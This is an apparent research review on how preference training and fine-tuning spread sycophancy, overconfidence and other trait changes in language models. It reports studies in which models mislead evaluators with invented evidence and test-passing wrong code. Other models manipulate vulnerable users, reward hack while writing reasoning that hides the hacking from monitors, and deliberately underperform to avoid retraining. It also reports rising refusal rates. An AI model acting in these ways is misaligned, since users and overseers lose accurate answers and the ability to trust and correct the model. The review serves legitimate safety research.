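Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer would win, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but at β = 0.1, even a 56% win rate would lead the ideal policy to increase the odds elevenfold.

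This regression cannot show how much of the preference is for sycophancy, because agreeing with a user who is right is appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated sycophancy from warranted agreement. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

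| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Arena voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in those cases. Arena's result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who label answers to their own prompts. However, HH workers also labelled answers to their own prompts, and they favoured agreement by only 3.4 points.

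Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, these margins do not control for other qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train a model on the labels. They point out a risk of reward misattribution, because a reward model trained on data in which most users are right may learn to favour agreement in general.

### From biased scores to sycophantic answers

For prompts that contain a false belief, Shapira and colleagues' covariance result becomes an exact condition. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing on a given prompt, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) among its agreeing and correcting answers. Under the ideal policy, sycophancy rises if and only if

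average over prompts of [ p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z ] > 0, where Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀

The expression in brackets is the change in the probability of agreement on one prompt. Averaging it over prompts shows how a reward model that favours agreement on only a minority of them can still raise sycophancy overall. Suppose training triples the odds of agreement on 35% of prompts and divides them by three on the other 65%. If the model starts at 50% on every prompt, agreement rises by 25 points on the smaller group and falls by 25 on the larger one, for an average fall of 7.5 points. If it starts at 10% on the larger group and still at 50% on the smaller one, agreement on the larger group falls by only 6.4 points, and the average rises by 4.6 points.

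Best-of-N selection has a similar formula, N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where g is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. This formula is exact and does not assume that training has reached an optimum.

Sharma and colleagues tried both best-of-N and reinforcement learning with the reward model for Claude 2, which had learned from human helpfulness labels and AI harmlessness labels. The results were mixed:

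| Type of sycophancy | Best of up to 32 answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer | Fell | No clear rise reported |
| Repeating the user's wrong attribution of a poem | Fell | Rose |
| Praising a text more because the user likes it | No clear fall reported | Rose |

With the same reward model, models repeated wrong attributions of poems more often in one test and less often in the other. The two tests, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, used different starting models. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, also involved training on other prompts, which could have affected the answers about poems.

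The researchers also created a less sycophantic version of the Claude 2 reward model by adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Selecting answers with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than the original did. The original model could therefore distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones to some extent, but its ordinary scores gave truth too little weight.

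AI judges can reward agreement even without human labellers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers used GRPO to train one copy of Llama 3.2 3B on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite.

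After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately more often than those trained on its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to nearly 3 at the end. However, the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. The effect is also small compared with that of personalisation. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any training.

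### Errors that labellers miss

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to test whether people recognise the truth when a false answer is persuasive. The Claude 2 reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher than a correction with no explanation in 95% of cases. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a related reward model.

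Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up. Harder misconceptions would cause labellers to miss more errors but would not obviously strengthen a general liking for agreement, so this pattern favours missed errors as the explanation.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence for that explanation. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model of similar size wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test it.

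The researchers trained the reading model with PPO in two separate runs, one using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
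|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it failed. An evaluator guessing between two answers would accept a wrong one about half the time, so after training the evaluators did worse than chance on these questions.

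A preference for agreement cannot explain this result, because no user had stated a belief. The evaluators had not become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote more tests for them. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and these became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore lay in rewards that missed errors, not in PPO itself.

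Training against the task-specific reward model made wrong answers more convincing even though that reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, so haste among labellers is not the whole explanation. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

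Only the Arena run used general-purpose preference data, and it is the run most relevant to ordinary training. Its accepted errors rose by 23.5 points, about as much as in the task-specific run.

### Claims made without regard to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In its main experiment, an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature. The assistant may be told that the cheapest product has the feature, be told that it doesn't, or be given no information about it, while the customer can see only the price. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

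| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The odds of a false or unfounded positive claim rose about 21-fold when the assistant had no information and 16-fold when it had information that the product lacked the feature. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating.

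To find out whether the model had lost track of the truth or stopped reporting it, the researchers estimated its internal belief p from the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. They compared this with its explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", using

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation of p and y|

The index is 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF, while the model's beliefs changed little. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

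The index can also rise when claims still depend entirely on beliefs. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a model claims "true" whenever its belief is above 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, though beliefs still fully determine the claims. The measured rise could therefore reflect a lower threshold for positive claims or indifference, and either change would mislead customers.

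RLHF also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, 57.8 points more common in the shopping scenarios. The estimated loss in the value of customers' purchases from each instance rose from 0.49 to 0.89 units. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF increased each of four kinds of bullshit by only about 8 to 10 points. An AI judge identified these behaviours, and human raters agreed only slightly with one another about what counted.

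The shopping experiment resembles an extreme case of undetected errors, since customers could not check what they were told before rating it. The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), which also tested a remedy in which evaluators saw simulated consequences before giving feedback. This left customers better off than immediate feedback did, and satisfaction remained high. The result supports missing information as a cause, although the training signal was satisfaction in a narrow task, not general-purpose preference data.

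Training on direct user feedback can also teach a model to treat people differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a test on typical users would miss the behaviour.

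### Confident wording and calibration

Preference training can also change how certain a model sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the texts human labellers rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). The bias was against expressions of doubt, as in the HH audit by Movva and colleagues.

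Reward models can penalize expressions of uncertainty so heavily that they score a wrong answer above a correct one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models. They made two copies of an answer and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

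The effect on trained policies is less clear. A standard measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama3-8B, the error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B without written reasoning, it rose on five of six datasets, by less than 0.02 each time.

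Gains in accuracy can hide a model's growing confidence by lowering its calibration error. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, and so rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

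In another run, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the policy to state its confidence, which gave the reward model's bias more opportunity to affect training. Llama's calibration error on TruthfulQA, without written reasoning, was 0.55 after this run, compared with 0.43 after ordinary PPO and 0.46 before PPO. When the researchers kept those prompts but used a reward model they had corrected for the bias, the error was 0.40. The two runs with confidence prompts differed only in the reward model, so this comparison is good evidence that the bias caused the extra overconfidence.

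Rewards not based on preferences can also make a model overconfident if they ignore its confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 3B was overconfident after training on correctness alone, but well calibrated after training with a reward based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome.

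### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined how much sycophancy was present before preference training. They ran three tests on three open models after each stage of training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. The second, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often it adopts an opinion the user has stated. The third measures social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating users or accepting their framing.

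| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Abandons correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Abandons correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Adopts opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Adopts opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Adopts opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
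| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, left it unchanged in one and reduced it in four. The average increase was only 0.3 points. SFT had much larger effects, and their direction depended on the test. It made all three models better at defending correct answers but more likely to adopt opinions and to validate users. Li and colleagues also found that most of the fall in truthfulness in their models came from SFT.

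Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 7B than Yang and colleagues did. They asked multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, then had the user object. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In Tülu 3, the rate fell slightly, so the two studies agree on the direction of the change for both models. Yang and colleagues used longer and more forceful challenges, and the SFT model already gave way to these 60% of the time.

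Nobody judged the answers in almost half of OLMo 3's preference pairs. The chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a switching rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed. The labels clearly affected switching, but this can't be explained by labellers preferring agreement or missing errors.

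Blank and colleagues trace the increase in sycophancy to the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 such pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's switching rate. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did. The preference pairs contain no obvious sycophancy, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the effect only slightly.

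Rates of changed answers are also hard to compare between training stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that they depend on both how strongly a user's claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose an objection has the same effect on two models, lowering the log-odds of the correct answer by 1. A model that was 55% sure will switch, because its log-odds fall from 0.2 to −0.8, but one that was 90% sure will not, because its log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.2. Post-training mostly changes how firmly models hold their answers, so a lower switching rate does not necessarily mean that a model defers less to users.

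How a model is challenged also affects whether it changes its answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that base models rarely abandon a correct answer after a bare objection, while post-trained models do so more often. Yang and colleagues found that base models often changed their answers, but the rebuttals in their experiments included arguments and citations.

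One experiment could separate the three explanations for sycophancy by varying only the preference labels. Three groups would label the same pairs of answers to prompts containing false beliefs: people who hold those beliefs, independent labellers, and independent labellers with an answer key. Researchers would then train a separate policy on each set of labels, starting from the same SFT model. If the answer key reduced sycophancy, missed errors would be a cause. If believers' labels produced more sycophancy than independent labellers' did, people's preference for answers that agree with them would be a cause. A fourth policy, trained on shuffled labels, would show how much sycophancy came from the starting model and from drift.

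## Experiments on spillover between safety-relevant traits and harm categories

The experiments on sycophancy and overconfidence each measured one kind of behaviour. Training can also change several traits together, as in Hunter and colleagues' study of 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests.

### A matrix of 24 traits

The researchers used up to four methods to induce a trait in each of three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They asked for the trait in a system prompt, gave eight examples of it in a few-shot prompt, trained the model on 50 example answers with SFT, or used GRPO to reward the model with an AI judge's score for the trait. After each run, they measured all 24 traits, using at least 100 test questions per trait.

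Some traits are close in meaning, and a question about cooperation might measure agreeableness as well. The researchers therefore scored every reference answer on every trait, then dropped or rewrote the questions that mixed several traits. They turned each judge score s, from 0 to 100, into

ln( q / (1 − q) ), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101

and averaged the results over a trait's test questions. The spillover S(A → B) is the change in this average for trait B, divided by B's standard deviation. A rise from 5 to 13 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 73, because each adds about 0.98 before the division. This suits harmful traits, which usually start near zero.

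Other traits moved about a quarter as far as the trained one, with a median ratio of 0.27 over 237 successful runs. If a run raised its own trait by 2 units, the others typically shifted by about half a unit, some up and some down. Stronger pushes caused more spillover. Some of it ran from traits that sound harmless to traits that don't. The largest such effects after SFT, averaged over the three models, were these:

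| Trained trait | Trait that also rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Cooperation training also made models less agreeable and less caring towards the user, by 0.52 units each. Human psychology would predict the opposite.

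These are the extremes among 552 ordered pairs of traits, and Hunter and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance has probably exaggerated them. All three models moved in the same direction in every row, which makes chance alone a somewhat less likely explanation. But the models trained on the same 50 answers for each trait, so if the cooperation answers happened to sound compliant or stern, all three could have learned that tone too.

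The researchers excluded runs that failed to change the trait they trained. In both instruction-trained models, SFT for agreeableness and for caring about the user failed in this way, probably because the models already scored highly on those traits. The SFT results that would be most useful are therefore missing, since they would help predict what happens when an already helpful model is given more training in helpfulness.

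### How much of the spillover is drift

Hunter and colleagues estimated drift in two ways. They averaged the change in a trait over all the runs that trained some other trait, and they trained three copies of each model on answers written for no trait in particular. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two estimates differed considerably:

| Trait | Average change after training other traits | Change after neutral training |
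|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Much of the rise in harmful compliance after cooperation training may therefore be unrelated to cooperation. Subtracting the average for other traits from 0.84 leaves 0.28, while subtracting the neutral figure leaves 0.69. These differences are rough because 0.84 is an average over three models. The two baselines may differ because answers written to strongly display any trait share a style, such as blunt personal opinions, that neutral answers lack.

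Across the 24 traits, drift in Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and instruction-trained models. Fine-tuning for any purpose seems to undo part of a model's earlier training. A developer who trains an instruction-following model on preference pairs could see refusals fall for this reason alone, and would need a control, such as training on shuffled labels, to identify the cause.

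Drift was also one of the best forecasts of SFT spillover. For each pair of traits, the researchers predicted that S(A → B) would equal the average change in B over the runs that trained neither A nor B. They compared this and several other forecasts with the results, using a rank correlation that is 1 if a forecast orders every pair correctly and about 0 if it is uninformative.

| Forecast of SFT spillover | Rank correlation with the result |
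|---|---|
| SFT for the same trait on the other models | 0.71 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, best case | 0.35 |
| Neutral training | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| Effect of B on A, as a forecast of A on B | 0.18 |

A forecast that did not use the trained trait did as well as prompting for that trait, and much better than asking Claude to reason about it. Claude did about as well with no theory of generalisation as with the best theory the researchers supplied. Only repeating the training on other models gave a clearly better forecast, and some of that improvement may come from drift the models share.

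### Different profiles for SFT and reinforcement learning

SFT and GRPO runs for the same trait produced only loosely similar spillover. Spillover was more symmetric under GRPO. The change in trait A from training trait B correlated with the change in B from training A at 0.56 under GRPO, compared with 0.18 under SFT.

The covariance formula may explain why the spillover between two traits is similar in both directions. When the reward is trait A's score, trait B starts to change at the rate Cov(A, B), measured over the model's own answers, and A starts to change at the same rate when the reward is B's score. The match is only approximate because the researchers tested the models on new prompts and scaled each trait separately.

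SFT trains a model to imitate answers that another model wrote, so training on one trait can affect a second trait more than training on the second affects the first. If every spiteful example also contains careless reasoning, SFT on spite will teach careless reasoning, even though SFT on careless reasoning need not teach spite. Hunter and colleagues found that training on spitefulness changed a model's style of reasoning far more than training on reasoning style changed its spitefulness.

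These experiments trained each trait directly, without preference pairs or labels for overall helpfulness, so their effect sizes don't apply to general-purpose preference data, which usually affects each trait more weakly but changes many at once. Developers using such data still need to measure drift, and the drift still depends on the training method. A developer who checks for spillover after SFT can't assume that reinforcement learning will produce the same profile.

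### Transfer between categories of harm

Safety training usually covers a list of harms, and developers want to know whether training against one category also reduces the others. In an early test, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) separated global harms, which people anywhere would recognise, from local harms, which take cultural knowledge to understand. One local example is the question of why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't receive an education.

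The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya model in six languages, using SFT and then DPO. Pairs about harmful requests made up 15% of the data, and general-purpose pairs based on UltraFeedback made up the rest. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to about 26% of local prompts and 36% of global ones.

| Harm pairs in the training data | Harmful answers, local prompts | Harmful answers, global prompts |
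|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on pairs about either local or global harm reduced both, and local pairs worked better than global pairs even on global prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as a sign that learning about one kind of harm carries over to the other. Some of the reduction could instead come from the general-purpose pairs, so a full test would compare these models with one trained on those pairs alone. Oddly, adding global pairs to local ones removed the advantage of the local ones, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise.

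GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and also judged the results, and it was more lenient than people. On a sample of answers from the model trained on both kinds of harm, people judged 30.5% harmful and GPT-4 14.4%. Local and global prompts also came from the same list of harm categories, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training on hate speech, for example, would change how a model handles private data.

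OpenAI has published results for separate subjects. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two ways to reward a model on safety-related prompts. Refusal training rewards the model for complying with safe requests and refusing unsafe ones. Safe-completion training scores the answer itself, with the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.1 earns 0.09. A refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives, with h = 0.5 and s = 1, earns 0.5.

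Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models with these methods and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, covering illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. The safe-completion model was at least as safe as the other model in most categories. It improved most on ambiguous requests about illicit behaviour and on malicious requests for hateful content. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although they think the additional failures were mostly minor.

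An average over all prompts would have hidden this decline. The results show that a new reward can affect categories unevenly, but they do not test transfer because the researchers did not hold any category out of training.

A direct test of transfer would leave out one category at a time. For example, one model would train on preference pairs from every category, and another would train on the same data with the privacy pairs replaced by neutral ones. A third, trained only on neutral pairs, would be the baseline for drift. If the model without privacy pairs still handled private data better than the neutral model, the improvement must have come from the other categories. Repeating this for each category would give a matrix like the one for traits.

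Research on model internals suggests one route for such transfer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared safety refusals with refusals because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set has one prompt for each kind of refusal and a nearly identical version of each that the model should answer. Subtracting the model's activations on the answerable version from those on the refused version gives a direction for that kind of refusal.

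In six models, Son and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means identical) at the layer where they matched best. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If training follows the same pattern, rewarding safety refusals would make a model say "I don't know" more often, and rewarding admissions of ignorance would have less effect on safety refusals. The study measured representations, so a training experiment would have to confirm this.

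### Emergent misalignment and helpful-only models

Emergent misalignment is a larger-scale form of spillover: training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated settings. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it when they trained models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved.

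Anthropic researchers later saw the same effect after reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the model learned reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the effect was strong on every evaluation the researchers used.

Black and colleagues tried to reproduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Their models reliably learned to hack the reward, but misalignment spread to only some evaluations. It spread more without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the models still hacked but wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the task, which would make the hacking harder for a monitor to catch.

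General-purpose preference labels rarely reward behaviour this bad, but they can reward hidden faults. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, for instance, a model learned to write incorrect programs that passed two simple tests.

Preference labels can also discourage refusals, as Arena votes do, and DPO can reduce refusals even when the labels favour refusing. In the extreme case, developers train helpful-only models to comply with every request, mainly to test for dangerous capabilities that an ordinary model would refuse to show. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), from a research programme at Anthropic, examined five of these models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two models based on Qwen.

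The five models' problems varied widely. Jinx, one of the Qwen models, often gave extreme answers to eight harmless questions, such as suggesting crimes or expressing a wish for world domination. The Sonnet 4 version did this much less often, mostly by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions. The Sonnet 4.5 version still refused many harmful requests and, like Jinx, often expressed regret after complying. Most of the five affirmed users' delusions. Most also kept complying with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they followed other system prompts.

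The existing models' training methods are not public, so the researchers trained their own models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on examples of compliance, mixed with mathematics problems. The new models developed many of the existing models' faults, and misalignment generally increased during training.

As a control, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of benign data. Harmful compliance then stayed low, and extreme misalignment did not appear, so drift from fine-tuning can't explain the result, at least for SFT, which was the only stage the control covered.

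The side effects also depended on the other data used alongside the compliance examples. The researchers wrote a constitution describing a helpful-only model with a consistent character and added questions and answers about it to the training data. In one version, they also trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution. These models complied with harmful requests as often as before, but they showed less misalignment elsewhere, expressed less regret, and were more likely to refuse when a system prompt told them to.

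After character training, the models still often affirmed delusions, even though part of the training was meant to prevent this. When a high score on an arithmetic test would have led to retraining, the models trained on synthetic documents deliberately did badly more often than the others. A few did so for goals that nobody had given them. Many helpful-only models were also less warm. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, they answered the question and ignored the loss.

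### Beneficial spillover

Spillover can also be beneficial. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on synthetic conversations designed to bring out 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and each had its own grading criteria. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was ordinary data. For comparison, the researchers trained a baseline model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation.

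The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple tests, 30 gains and 3 declines were statistically significant.

Some of those evaluations resemble the training conversations, so the researchers ran a stricter test. They trained another model whose only special data was health conversations and gave it 19 evaluations on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the reverse test, a model whose special data excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

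The most informative run for general-purpose preference labels kept all the special conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved seven. The improvement therefore depended on the reward, not just on exposure to difficult conversations. This result does not rule out side effects from rewarding helpfulness, because the change affected only 5% of the data and the baseline's ordinary training may well have rewarded helpfulness already.

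The paper's error bars cover variation between answers but not between training runs, and one result suggests that variation between runs could matter. The beneficial-trait model scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, while the baseline scored 23.4%. Replacing a twentieth of the data with conversations about honesty and fairness may have improved programming, or the two runs may have differed by chance. An unusually poor baseline probably doesn't explain the gains in alignment, though, because the run that rewarded general helpfulness scored close to the baseline on the same evaluations.

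One side effect was a higher refusal rate, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals do not account for all of the improvement, because the trained model still scored higher in 19 of 20 evaluations on prompts that neither model refused.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether they could undo the improvement. When a prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average health score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally.

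Further training on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trained model, especially outside health. But the comparison model here had not yet gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

In a replication with open models, Samyani and Jozdien (2026, *Beneficial Trait RL*) reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, including the gains in domains left out of training and the resistance to harmful persona prompts. The effects were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room for improvement.

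Large differences in training may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that cooperation training increased harmful compliance. Hunter and colleagues trained on 50 example answers that displayed a single trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good judgement in situations where values compete, so a cooperative but harmful answer would have scored badly.

### The persona account

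The persona account tries to explain why spillover can reach so far from the training data. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic set it out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Later training then changes how likely each character is to produce the model's answers, much as evidence changes probabilities under Bayes' rule:

P(persona | training answers) ∝ P(persona) × P(training answers | persona)

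Suppose a model starts with 99% of the weight on a careful assistant and 1% on a careless one, and the careless one is three times as likely to produce each training answer. After five answers, the odds of the careless assistant rise from 1:99 to 243:99, which gives it 71% of the weight. Its other habits also become more likely, including those that never appeared in the training data.

OpenAI found internal features that correspond to misaligned personas and distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. Some misaligned reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. A little further fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment, even with data unrelated to the original training. This makes sense if the original training had changed which character the model was most likely to adopt without changing its knowledge and skills.

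Training on descriptions of behaviour can have a similar effect to training on examples of it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites Tice and colleagues' finding that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse. In the helpful-only experiments, some base models that had learned to follow instructions only from mathematics problems later refused harmful requests, although the problems contained no refusals. Pretraining had apparently already taught them how an AI assistant behaves.

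The trait matrix gives more mixed evidence. Of the 24 traits, 19 have close counterparts in human psychology, and Hunter and colleagues found that these 19 fell into the same three groups in all three models. One group combined sycophancy with narcissism, risk-taking and power-seeking. Another contrasted care and agreeableness with punitiveness and spite, and the third combined honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. Together they accounted for about half of the variation between runs, as one might expect if training selects among characters with bundles of related traits.

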